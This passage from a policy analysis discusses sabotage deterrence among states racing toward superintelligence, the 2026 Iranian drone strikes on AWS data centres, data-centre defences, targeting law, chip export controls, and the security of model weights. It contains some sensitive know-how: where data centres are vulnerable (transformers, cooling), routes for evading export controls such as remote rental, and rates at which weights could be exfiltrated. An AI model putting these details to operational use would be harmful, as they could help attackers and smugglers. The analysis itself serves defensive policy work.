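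Two and a half years can be enough for diplomacy. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the ABM Treaty in about that long, from November 1969 to May 1972, though neither had just bombed the other. The strike model's creator argues that time gained by force is of low quality, because the victim would have learned that the attacker was a threat. The victim would probably move its work into protected sites under military control and concentrate on AI that could defeat the attacker. Safety researchers would have more time but less access and influence.

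Milder sabotage might delay a rival with fewer drawbacks. If covert interference cut a rival's pace of progress by 20%, a five-year project would take 15 months longer, about the same delay as the continuing destruction of 90% of its compute would cause in the example with improving algorithms. But the interference would have to begin years in advance, because the same 20% cut would add only three months if it began in the last year of a project. The 20% is only an illustration, since nobody has published an estimate for cyberattacks or economic pressure as detailed as the one for strikes.

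### Whether a leader would risk war for it

In the earlier example of preventive war, a state that was certain its rival would otherwise become dominant gained 0.45 from each year of delay and lost 100 if it suffered nuclear retaliation. A one-month delay is therefore worth about 0.04, so an attack makes sense only if the chance of nuclear retaliation is below about 0.04%. A delay of two and a half years is worth about 1.1, which raises the limit to about 1.1%.

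The longer delay, however, requires repeated attacks. Suppose the attacker strikes every month for 30 months and each strike has an independent 0.5% chance of leading to nuclear retaliation. The total chance is about 14%, far above the 1.1% limit. To stay under that limit, the attacker would have to keep the risk from each strike below one in 2,500. These numbers depend on how much a leader fears domination, but any leader would face the same problem, because the attacks most likely to work also carry the greatest risk of starting a war.

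A government might act anyway if it thought that waiting was just as dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that second place is worth almost nothing. Leaders who accept that assumption have much less to lose by carrying out a threat of sabotage than leaders who trust their nuclear deterrent to protect them.

Oscar Delaney, writing for IAPS, lists several reasons for China to hesitate before attacking American AI projects. It might expect severe retaliation, particularly if the United States had publicly promised it. American AI infrastructure is also closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, so Washington could see an attack on it as the start of a much wider campaign. And while states already carry out cyberattacks on each other, missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would be a radical departure.

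Delaney adds that the United States might not believe a Chinese threat, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. China could show it was serious by starting with small attacks and escalating gradually. It might not need to do much damage. If it had tampered with an American model, or merely claimed to have, the US military might no longer trust that model with sensitive work. A war over Taiwan would also make attacks on AI infrastructure seem less outlandish, since the two countries would already be fighting.

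Hendrycks and Khoja think political norms will change as officials come to understand what superintelligence could do. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands also routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology, even when little is at stake, so plans for sabotage will probably exist. This is weaker evidence that a president or general secretary would approve one, since governments plan for many wars they never choose to fight.

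The victim's response is just as uncertain. Abecassis worries that a government might let private companies continue because it feared that any interference would make it lose the race. He also thinks sabotage could deter a state that would gain on average by racing, because leaders often dislike large risks and might not accept a high chance of losing an enormous investment or starting a war.

### Whether the weaker state has the means

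The state that is behind has the most reason to attack but may be the least able to. In the strike model, a serious attack involves several dozen targets, and the model's creator considers a Chinese attack on that scale almost infeasible. China would have to destroy far more than the United States would in an attack on China, and Chinese forces are less able to operate far from home. Disrupting the American chip supply would also hurt China, which still relies heavily on imported chips. American retaliation in kind could leave China further behind.

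Even a successful attack might not close the gap for long. If one state had 70% of the world's compute and its rival had 9%, the rival would have to destroy 87% of the leader's stock to draw level. If both states then added as much compute over the next year as they would have without the attack, enough to grow their original stocks 2.5-fold, the leader would end the year with about five times as much as its rival.

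Delaney is less pessimistic about China's chances and expects that a determined China could sabotage American AI somewhat effectively without using nuclear weapons. But Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal the weights of an advanced American model instead of fighting, though it would have less compute to run them on.

Other nuclear powers may have even less to lose. Delaney suggests that Russia has a stronger motive for sabotage than China because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country in this position might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. An agreement between the United States and China would not remove that danger, because Russia could fear a superintelligence they built together as much as one built by either alone.

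### Whether mutual restraint could be stable

One early critic of MAIM argues that it has no stable equilibrium in which both states hold back. Nuclear deterrence has one because a state that attacks can expect its own destruction. Sabotage only damages a project, while the rewards of superintelligence might be limitless. The critic therefore gives the winner an infinite payoff and finds that racing always beats cooperating, and that attacking the other side's project also becomes more attractive than cooperating.

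The infinite payoff decides the result by itself. If the prize were really infinite, even a 99% chance of nuclear destruction would not deter a state from trying to win it, so no threat of any kind could work. Finite payoffs give a more useful answer. In this example, the leader's payoff comes first and its rival's second:

| | Rival waits | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 0, 0 | −20, −30 |
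| Leader races | 100, −100 | −40, −30 |

If neither state can see what the other is doing, one of them always has a reason to change course. The leader would race if it expected its rival to wait, but the rival would sabotage a leader it expected to race. If the leader held back for fear of sabotage, the rival would have no reason to attack. The only equilibrium is for each to choose at random, with the leader racing 30% of the time and the rival attacking 83% of the time. In 58% of cases, the rival would attack a leader that was holding back. Both states would do better if each could count on the other's restraint.

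The result changes if the rival can observe the leader's choice before deciding, because it would then attack only if the leader raced. The leader would get −40 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it would hold back and the rival would not attack. This stable outcome is possible, but it requires good intelligence about the leader's choice and sabotage that works. If the leader could recover from an attack and still expect a payoff of 30, it would race even if it were certain of being attacked.

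The critic is therefore right to worry about states that cannot see each other's projects, but wrong to conclude that deterrence by sabotage can never be stable. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections and continuing talks partly so that states can learn about each other's projects. Although inspectors can reveal that a state is racing, neither inspections nor talks would help with the second requirement, because they would not make sabotage more effective.

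### When only the most dangerous threats are left

Cyberattacks are the most believable threat because states already use them and they kill few people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that cyberattacks will always be available. A large project with government backing could use many AI systems to find and fix its own security flaws. They also note that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars involving the leading cyber powers. If cyberattacks and other covert sabotage were unavailable, states could threaten only missile strikes.

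Even imperfect defences would cause this problem if they left one frightened nuclear power unable to carry out cyberattacks, or made its attacks too weak to matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that mistakenly believes a rival is training its most advanced AI in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has started to hide its work. To keep its deterrent credible, the government might fire missiles at the building and risk a nuclear war.

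Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project properly would be costly. If a state did so anyway, ignored small acts of sabotage meant as warnings, and refused both inspections and talks, its rivals would have ample evidence of its hostile intentions and could consider how to respond.

This reply is right that security costs money and slows researchers down, though AI may make it cheaper. But fortification is poor evidence of hostility, because a company that fears criminals or spies would take many of the same precautions. The reply also leaves open what the rivals should do if milder sabotage no longer works. They would have to choose between accepting the project and making the threats that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear.

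Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a government will be deterred only if it already believes that others see its project as a threat and might attack it. Some officials may never get that message, which is also a danger in nuclear crises, but governments can reduce the risk by talking to each other. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records that the Chinese and American heads of state met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Diplomats could use the dialogue to explain which projects would alarm their governments, although an explicit threat of sabotage might end it.

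## Defending data centres against physical attack

*Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, 2025) warned in September 2025 of physical attacks on data centres, but noted that there was no precedent to study. Iran carried out such an attack six months later.

### The attacks of March 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at neighbouring states that host American forces. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organisations. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it.

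According to 404 Media, AWS at first said only that "objects" had struck a site and started a fire. The next day AWS confirmed that they were drones. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) quotes the company's statement, which describes structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from fighting the fires. AWS divides each region into zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that an accident should affect only one zone. The attack left two of the three UAE zones "significantly impaired". The third kept running, but some of its services were also affected because they depended on the other two.

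Customers noticed at once. Two payment firms reported disruption, mobile banking failed intermittently at Emirates NBD and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, and the taxi and delivery company Careem needed 48 hours to restore its services fully (Inverarity, 2026, *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat*).

American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, according to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026). On 11 March a strike hit another data centre, linked to Iran's Bank Sepah, which held salary records for the army and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the strike disrupted soldiers' pay. The same day, a news outlet affiliated with the Guard published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. They belonged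 to seven American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia.

Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, and about a month after the first attack, another damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles later struck the Bahrain site too.

On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what the region's backup design could withstand. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups or copying data they could still reach. AWS said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

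### From a cloud region to a frontier training site

Cloud companies design their backups for accidents, which rarely strike two places at once. If each of three zones is out of action 1% of the time and the failures are independent, at least two will be down together only about 0.03% of the time. The failures are no longer independent when an attacker targets all three zones. An attacker with an 80% chance of disabling each zone has about a 90% chance of disabling at least two. Keeping copies in another country would help much more than adding another zone nearby, since AWS places the zones of a region within 100 kilometres of each other.

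The wider network coped well with the attacks. They caused local disruption in the Gulf, whereas earlier software faults at AWS caused outages around the world (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*, Associated Press).

A site in the United States or China that trains frontier models would differ from these targets in several ways, including its distance from attackers. Iran was attacking countries across a narrow sea, whereas the Modern War Institute expects location inside a large country to protect data centres from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. But an attacker can bring small drones close to a distant target before launching them, as Ukraine did in June 2025 when it attacked air bases deep inside Russia.

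A large training run is also harder to move than a bank's website, which can switch to servers in another region. The run needs tens of thousands of connected chips, and few other sites could take it over, even if the developer had backups of the model.

The political risks differ most. Iran was already under attack by the United States, so the threat of American retaliation could do little to deter it. A Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas, or an American one on a data centre in China, could start a war between nuclear powers. The events of 2026 are therefore good evidence that cheap drones can disable commercial data centres near a war zone, but weak evidence that a great power would bomb another's AI project.

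They are more directly relevant to frontier sites in the Gulf. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster under construction for OpenAI and its partners. The video included a map that purportedly showed the site's location. That location had not been public, but The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, confirms that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base.

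### Why large AI sites are exposed

A large AI site is hard to hide or move. The UAE campus that includes Stargate was originally planned to cover ten square miles, and a site planned in Texas would draw 11 gigawatts. Such sites will hold a growing share of a country's computing power, so an attacker would have fewer targets to find.

Data centres depend on equipment outside the computer halls. A rack of AI chips can use more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. If cooling stops, operators must shut the chips down quickly or risk damaging them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that losing transformers, generators or cooling can take a large cluster offline, even if the chips survive. Batteries and generators help in a blackout,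 but they are also on the site and need protection.

Operators designed their existing security for a different threat. Guards, fences and cameras keep out intruders, not missiles.

### What each defence would buy

Governments and companies can try to stop an attack, limit the damage or recover faster. The costs and delays below are approximate, because few operators have built these defences for an AI site.

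| Defence | Main benefit | Cost | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence | Stops drones and some missiles | High and continuing | Short if the armed forces have equipment to spare | A large attack can overwhelm it |
| Hardening | Limits damage from small drones and near misses | Moderate | Some extra construction time | Heavy missiles, and damage to outside power lines |
| Burial | Protects against most conventional weapons | Very high | Years | Power, cooling and entrances still reach the surface |
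| Dispersal | Prevents one attack from destroying everything | High, because each site needs its own power, cooling and guards | Depends on grid connections | Training across sites needs fast links, which an enemy could cut |
| Spare equipment | Shortens outages | Low compared with the site | Years to build up stocks | Does nothing to prevent the damage |
| Siting at home | Puts the site out of range of many weapons | Depends on land and power | Often long waits for power | Sabotage and long-range missiles |
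| Siting on a military base | Adds guards and perhaps air defence | Moderate | Depends on the base | An enemy may attack the base anyway |

The UAE is considering most of these measures at once. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the country was likely to replace its single 5-gigawatt campus with a network of sites. Officials were considering putting some sites underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The redesign includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably also blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

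Air defence works best against small attacks. If it has a 95% chance of stopping each drone, an attack by 20 drones still has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. On a campus of several square miles, one drone might damage only part of one building, which could be acceptable. Repeated attacks are harder to withstand, and Brookings doubts that air defence, reinforced buildings or even burial would reliably protect a site against sustained swarms of cheap drones or the loss of its outside power. Missiles are a greater problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic ones.

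Spare equipment gets less attention but could make a large difference. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* reports that delivery of large transformers once took less than a year and can now take more than four, and that only two American plants can make the largest units that important data centres need. An attack that destroyed a few transformers could therefore leave billions of dollars' worth of undamaged chips idle for years, unless the owner or the government had stored replacements. The institute proposes a national reserve of such parts, with priority for selected clusters of data centres that it calls "National Compute Nodes".

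Dispersal costs more because it requires spare computing capacity as well as spare parts. A fully duplicated system has twice the power, cooling and AI hardware it needs, so a $30 billion cluster would become a $60 billion one. There is also little unused capacity to fall back on. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that data-centre availability is about 1% and that about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May. An owner with duplicate hardware will be tempted to use all of it for research, leaving nothing in reserve in case of an attack.

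### Whether burial is practical

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying a frontier project would be a poor defence against sabotage because it would be too slow and expensive. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as for a standard data centre, adding several years, and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would also be much harder than cooling today's smaller underground installations. If the project later needed ten times as many chips, enlarging the site would be prohibitively difficult. Insiders and hackers could still damage it, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

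The time and cost estimates are unsourced, and there appears to be no independent engineering estimate for an underground AI site of this size. Comparisons with other projects give only a rough check.

The time estimate looks reasonable. Construction of Stargate UAE began in 2025, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026. If it took three to five times as long, the first capacity would arrive three to five years after construction began. The United States needed about five years in the 1960s to excavate and equip Cheyenne Mountain, an air-defence command centre in Colorado that covers only about five acres. Tunnelling has improved since, and companies in the United States, Europe and China have avoided much of the digging by putting data centres in old mines, bunkers and caves. But few such spaces could hold a gigawatt of chips and remove their heat.

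The cost estimate is harder to judge because it covers the whole project. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, a 5-gigawatt site would cost $150 billion above ground. Much of that pays for chips, which would cost the same underground. If buildings, power and cooling make up 30% of the price and burial triples that part, the cost would rise to $48 billion per gigawatt, or $240 billion for the whole site. "Several hundred billion" is therefore plausible for a very large project, but in this example $150 billion of the total would be spent even without burial.

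For a government in a race, the delay from building underground may matter more than the added cost. If a country's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it will have almost 16 times as much after three years. Designers would have to guess years in advance how large a frontier site should be, and the site might be too small by the time it opened.

### At home, abroad or on a base

Building AI data centres abroad can be faster and cheaper. Gulf states offer energy, capital and quick permits, while American projects can wait years for grid connections and increasingly face local opposition. Brookings warns that a foreign site also exposes chips and model weights to the host country's laws and spies, and gives the host leverage over the United States. No agreement with the host can guarantee that the data centres will be safe from physical attack.

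The attacks may already be changing these calculations. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not signed a lease for the one-fifth of the UAE campus it was expected to take, more than a year after the announcement.

A military base offers trained guards and possibly air defence, but it can also attract attacks. Iran has repeatedly targeted Al Dhafra, the base near Stargate UAE. In the United States, bases far from any fighting would mainly help against intruders and saboteurs. Companies already plan to build 67% of new American data centres in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. This partly meets Hendrycks and colleagues' recommendation that large AI sites be far from cities.

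### Who is responsible in the United States

The American armed forces defend the country's airspace, but no federal agency leads the protection of data centres. A national security memorandum of April 2024, known as NSM-22, lists 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, such as energy and water, and assigns an agency to each. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, found in June 2026 that AI data centres had no sector of their own. They fall under several agencies with different rules, and none is responsible for studying new threats or leading the response to an attack.

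Other gaps follow from this one:

- Federal security rules for cloud services cover systems that federal agencies use. They do not extend to most private operators of critical infrastructure, although those operators increasingly depend on AI too.
- Nothing in federal law requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre.
- Companies rarely report physical intrusions, because they do not have to, so officials cannot tell how common they are.
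- No legal framework sets out what the government owes to privately owned American AI sites abroad, or who is liable if an attack disables them.

The American Security Project wants data centres to become the seventeenth US critical infrastructure sector, with minimum standards for physical and digital security. It also wants a permanent body to coordinate the agencies responsible for water, power and communications. By its estimate, closing the gaps would take at least $500 billion of additional investment in AI compute by 2030, but only $2 billion in physical and digital defences. The $2 billion could pay for guards, barriers and better monitoring, which suit the domestic threats the organisation considers most likely, such as insiders and extremists, but it is far too little to protect every large site from missiles.

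Britain went further in 2024 by designating data centres as critical national infrastructure. The government set up a team to monitor threats and promised operators priority access to its security agencies. (Leeds Beckett University (2026) says the United States has made a similar designation, but the American Security Project's more detailed account contradicts this.) The British approach establishes who in government should respond to an emergency, but it doesn't provide air defences for the buildings.

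CSIS proposes that the US government treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States, but doesn't specify which companies it means. It also recommends sharing intelligence with them earlier and perhaps insuring them against acts of war. The threat of retaliation might deter a country that is still at peace with the United States. It could also force a president to choose between escalating over a damaged data centre in a distant country and losing credibility by doing nothing.

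### When a data centre is a lawful target

Once a war has begun, the law of armed conflict allows attacks on military objectives and prohibits attacks on civilian objects. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* sets out the test. A data centre is a military objective if it meets both of these conditions:

1. Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
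2. Destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A data centre that analyses intelligence or runs AI for an army's operations would normally qualify as a military target. The particular site has to serve the military, so a company's contract with the army is not enough. If the attacker is in doubt, the prevailing view is that it must treat the site as civilian. On that view, it may not bomb a building to find out what is inside, which is roughly the reason Iranian state television gave for the March attacks.

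Just Security found no public evidence that any military was using the AWS sites. If no military was using them or almost certain to use them later, the strikes were unlawful. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the strikes likely war crimes, though it concedes that there is too little information to decide.

Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. Suppose an army uses 5% of the servers in a building, while banks and hospitals use the rest. The whole building can then be a military objective, but lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must count the damage to the other 95%. The United States and Israel hold that it need not, although it must still consider harm to people and to other buildings. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must weigh damage to the civilian servers too, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm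 would be excessive compared with the military advantage. On this view, the attacker must also use a less destructive method, such as a cyber operation, if one is feasible.

Lost services count for less in the calculation than a civilian might expect. The loss of medical services that people's health depends on is included, but trouble reaching a bank account is not unless it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger.

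Armies can reduce the danger by keeping their data in separate buildings from civilian data. Hickey and colleagues explain that this is difficult because cloud companies often run both on the same machines and separate them only through software. South Korea built a dedicated military data centre, which keeps civilian services away from a military target but also puts many military secrets in one place. North Korean hackers stole about 235 gigabytes of classified files from it in 2016.

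These rules are hard to apply to a frontier training site. According to Just Security, a data centre can be a lawful target because of its current or planned use, but not merely because it trained a model that an army later used. A site where a company trains a general-purpose model would therefore have a strong claim to civilian status, while one where a defence ministry trains a model to control weapons would not. Turning private laboratories into a national project could make their data centres lawful targets in a war.

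The law governing conduct during a war does not justify starting one. A separate body of law governs when states may use force at all, and a government that bombed a rival's data centre in peacetime to prevent superintelligence would have to satisfy both.

### How a rival might see a fortified site

A government may fortify its data centres only because it fears terrorists or regional powers, but the same protection would weaken a rival's threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify AI projects, and warn that even rumours of fortification could cause alarm.

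Some defences alarm rival states less than others. Fences, drone jammers and spare transformers protect against many attackers but would not save a site from a determined great power. Burying the country's largest training cluster under a mountain makes most sense as a defence against an enemy with heavy missiles, so a rival that has them would reasonably conclude that it was the expected attacker.

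How a rival interprets underground construction also depends on the circumstances. The UAE has an obvious reason to consider it, because Iran has attacked data centres there. If the United States or China built underground without having suffered an attack, its rival would have to guess why. The rival could watch the excavation by satellite for years, knowing that an attack would become harder once the chips were underground.

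## Keeping chips and model weights out of a rival's hands

Guards and interceptors can protect a data centre from attack, but they do not stop a rival from buying the same chips or copying the model inside. People often use "securing compute" to mean preventing both. Controlling chips is the main way to deny a rival the means to build advanced AI, and guarding model weights is the main way to stop it from taking what others have built. Hendrycks and colleagues call these compute security and information security. They want both mainly to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, whereas American chip policy mostly targets China.

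### Why governments can control chips

Ideas are hard to stop at a border. Many people believe that DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on OpenAI's know-how. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) mentions two ways it could have done so: training on the outputs of an OpenAI model, which is called distillation, or informal conversations at Silicon Valley parties. Chips are physical, and their supply chain narrows to a few companies:

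- ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.
- One Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, makes most of the chips in AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).
- Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that provide more than 60% of the world's AI compute.
- Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

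The United States began restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019 and of AI chips in 2022. Exporters need a licence, and for three years officials refused licences for advanced AI chips by default. The rules also cover chips that foreign companies such as TSMC make with American technology.

### How much compute each country has

Estimates differ because they count different things. The table takes some figures from the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) and others from *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), the bank MUFG's summary of other organisations' data. The rest come from Epoch AI. 蕃新聞 reported Epoch AI's latest estimates, which rely largely on customs records, in October 2026. The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* and *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

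| Source | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | High-performance AI compute in each country, 2025 | About 75% | – |
| MUFG | Frontier AI compute, 2025–26 | About 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, reported by 蕃新聞 | AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Epoch AI | AI chips owned by companies, end of 2025 | 71% for the five largest owners alone | Just over 5% |

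The American lead is growing, as the United States accounted for 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% by performance, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. 蕃新聞 attributes this to China's reliance on weaker chip models and to export controls.

### How a larger share becomes a lead

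More compute lets a country train larger models, run more experiments and put more AI researchers to work. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also describe a commercial loop in which stronger models attract customers, whose payments fund more chips.

Suppose research speed grows with the square root of compute, because researchers increasingly duplicate each other's work. A country with 72% of the world's compute would progress about 2.7 times as fast as one with 10%. In the toy model of an intelligence explosion in which each generation doubles research speed, the leader would complete all its improvements within two years, while the follower would need 2.7 years to complete its first.

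However, a country's compute does not all belong to one project. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that organisations other than the top laboratories use much of the world's AI compute. If the leading American developer had a quarter of its country's compute, or 18% of the world's, and China pooled all of its own in one project, the American project would be only about 1.3 times as fast as China's. In the toy model, China would then finish about eight months behind.

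Better algorithms also weaken controls over time. CNAS cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a country with 10% of the world's compute and no new chips could do in about 23 months what a country with 72% can do today. The leader would also have advanced by then, so controls can preserve a gap but can't stop a rival from advancing.

### How chips and computing power get through

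Smugglers can send chips to a permitted country and then on to China. Chinese firms can also buy them through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reports that companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may have obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips this way, after the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a Biden-era worldwide licensing rule. A year later, the Commerce Department's export-control office stated in guidance that firms with a Chinese parent needed a licence wherever they were (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

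Remote rental is harder to police because no chip has to enter China. A data centre in a third country buys the chips legally and sells computing time over the internet. American officials suspect that China could get access to chips by both routes through Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly ending up in China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the company is also suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access.

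### American rules in December 2026

In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on chips below certain limits, and now considers sales to China case by case. Compute Law Blog gives the limits as a "total processing performance" of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 falls below both, but its newer Blackwell chips do not. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists conditions including a 25% tariff, a cap on volume and independent testing.

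In November the department tightened the rules on remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" to mean any AI, as a recent executive order requires. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

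The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. That equals about 760 Nvidia H100s, or a little over a third of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3. The threshold applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones, so smaller amounts of computing power at several unconnected sites could escape it. Splitting chips between sites would be of little use for one large training run, which needs them closely connected, but it would matter more in an intelligence explosion, because many copies of an AI researcher can work separately.

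Congress may go further. A defence bill released on 8 December would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months, require businesses to track their chips and press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). It would also give Congress power over advanced chip exports. The House had not voted on the bill at the time of the report.

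### Checking where a chip is

The tracking measure comes from the Chip Security Act, which would allow facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips themselves. For example, a trusted server in Singapore could send a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from the server, would need at least 25 milliseconds, and a smuggler could not shorten that time.

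The American semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

The details of the Chip Security Act could still weaken it. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, points out that the March version allows "periodic" inspections, which a company could prepare for by moving chips beforehand. That version also gives officials up to a year to impose the first requirements, so chips sold before then might never carry a tracker. Those chips would soon be a minority, however. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI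 compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate today's stock would be less than a third of the total in a year.

Location checks also don't detect remote rental. A customer in Beijing can use a chip in Singapore that passes every check, so officials still need to know who the data centre's customers are.

### Why one theft can erase a lead

A state that steals model weights skips the training run and all the research behind it. Suppose the leader is a year ahead and progresses 2.7 times as fast as its rival. If the rival steals the leader's latest model and can use it fully, the gap falls to zero. The leader then pulls ahead again because it has more chips, but it needs about 19 months to regain a one-year lead. A rival that stole every new model would never be further behind than the time between thefts.

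But with a seventh of the leader's compute, the rival could run only about a seventh as many copies of a stolen model, so chip controls reduce the damage from theft without preventing it.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
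|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One hobbyist, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' routine operations | 100 professionals, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

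A rival that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would have a strong reason to mount the last kind of attack. A billion dollars is about 0.15% of the $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect large American technology companies to spend on compute clusters in 2026. Nevo and colleagues thought level 5 was out of reach in 2024 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

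Developers have aimed lower. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections, at roughly level 3, against criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not against states that target the company specifically. One of the measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At a gigabit a second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours. A limit of ten megabits a second would make this take more than 18 days, giving staff time to notice. Google DeepMind's safety framework, revised in 2025, recommends roughly level 4 for models that could automate AI research.

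The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called for new standards to make military and intelligence data centres able to resist the most capable states. These standards would resemble level 5, but they would not cover the commercial sites where companies train frontier models. There appears to be no public evidence that any frontier developer had reached level 5 by late 2026. The November chip rule removed the separate export classification for model weights, which the Biden administration had created but nobody had enforced.

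### What tighter security costs

Hendrycks and colleagues list the balance between security and productivity among the problems that technology alone cannot solve. Researchers work more slowly if they need approval to see a model or cannot connect it to outside tools. Suppose a developer is a year ahead and has a 50% chance of losing that lead to theft this year. If better security cut the chance to 10%, it would save 4.8 months of lead on average. A 20% slowdown in research would take away 2.4 months, so the security would be worthwhile unless it slowed research by more than 40%.

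Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a model is safe. Assessments like METR's at Anthropic require access to internal data and staff, and each visitor given that access is another possible source of leaks. A laboratory could admit a few vetted inspectors, but independent researchers and journalists would learn less.

Resisting a leading state would also lead a company to work more closely with its own government, which, as Aschenbrenner notes, can provide protection that a company cannot. Officials who provide this protection may expect a say in who works at the company and what it publishes.

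### Whether a secure lead buys time for safety

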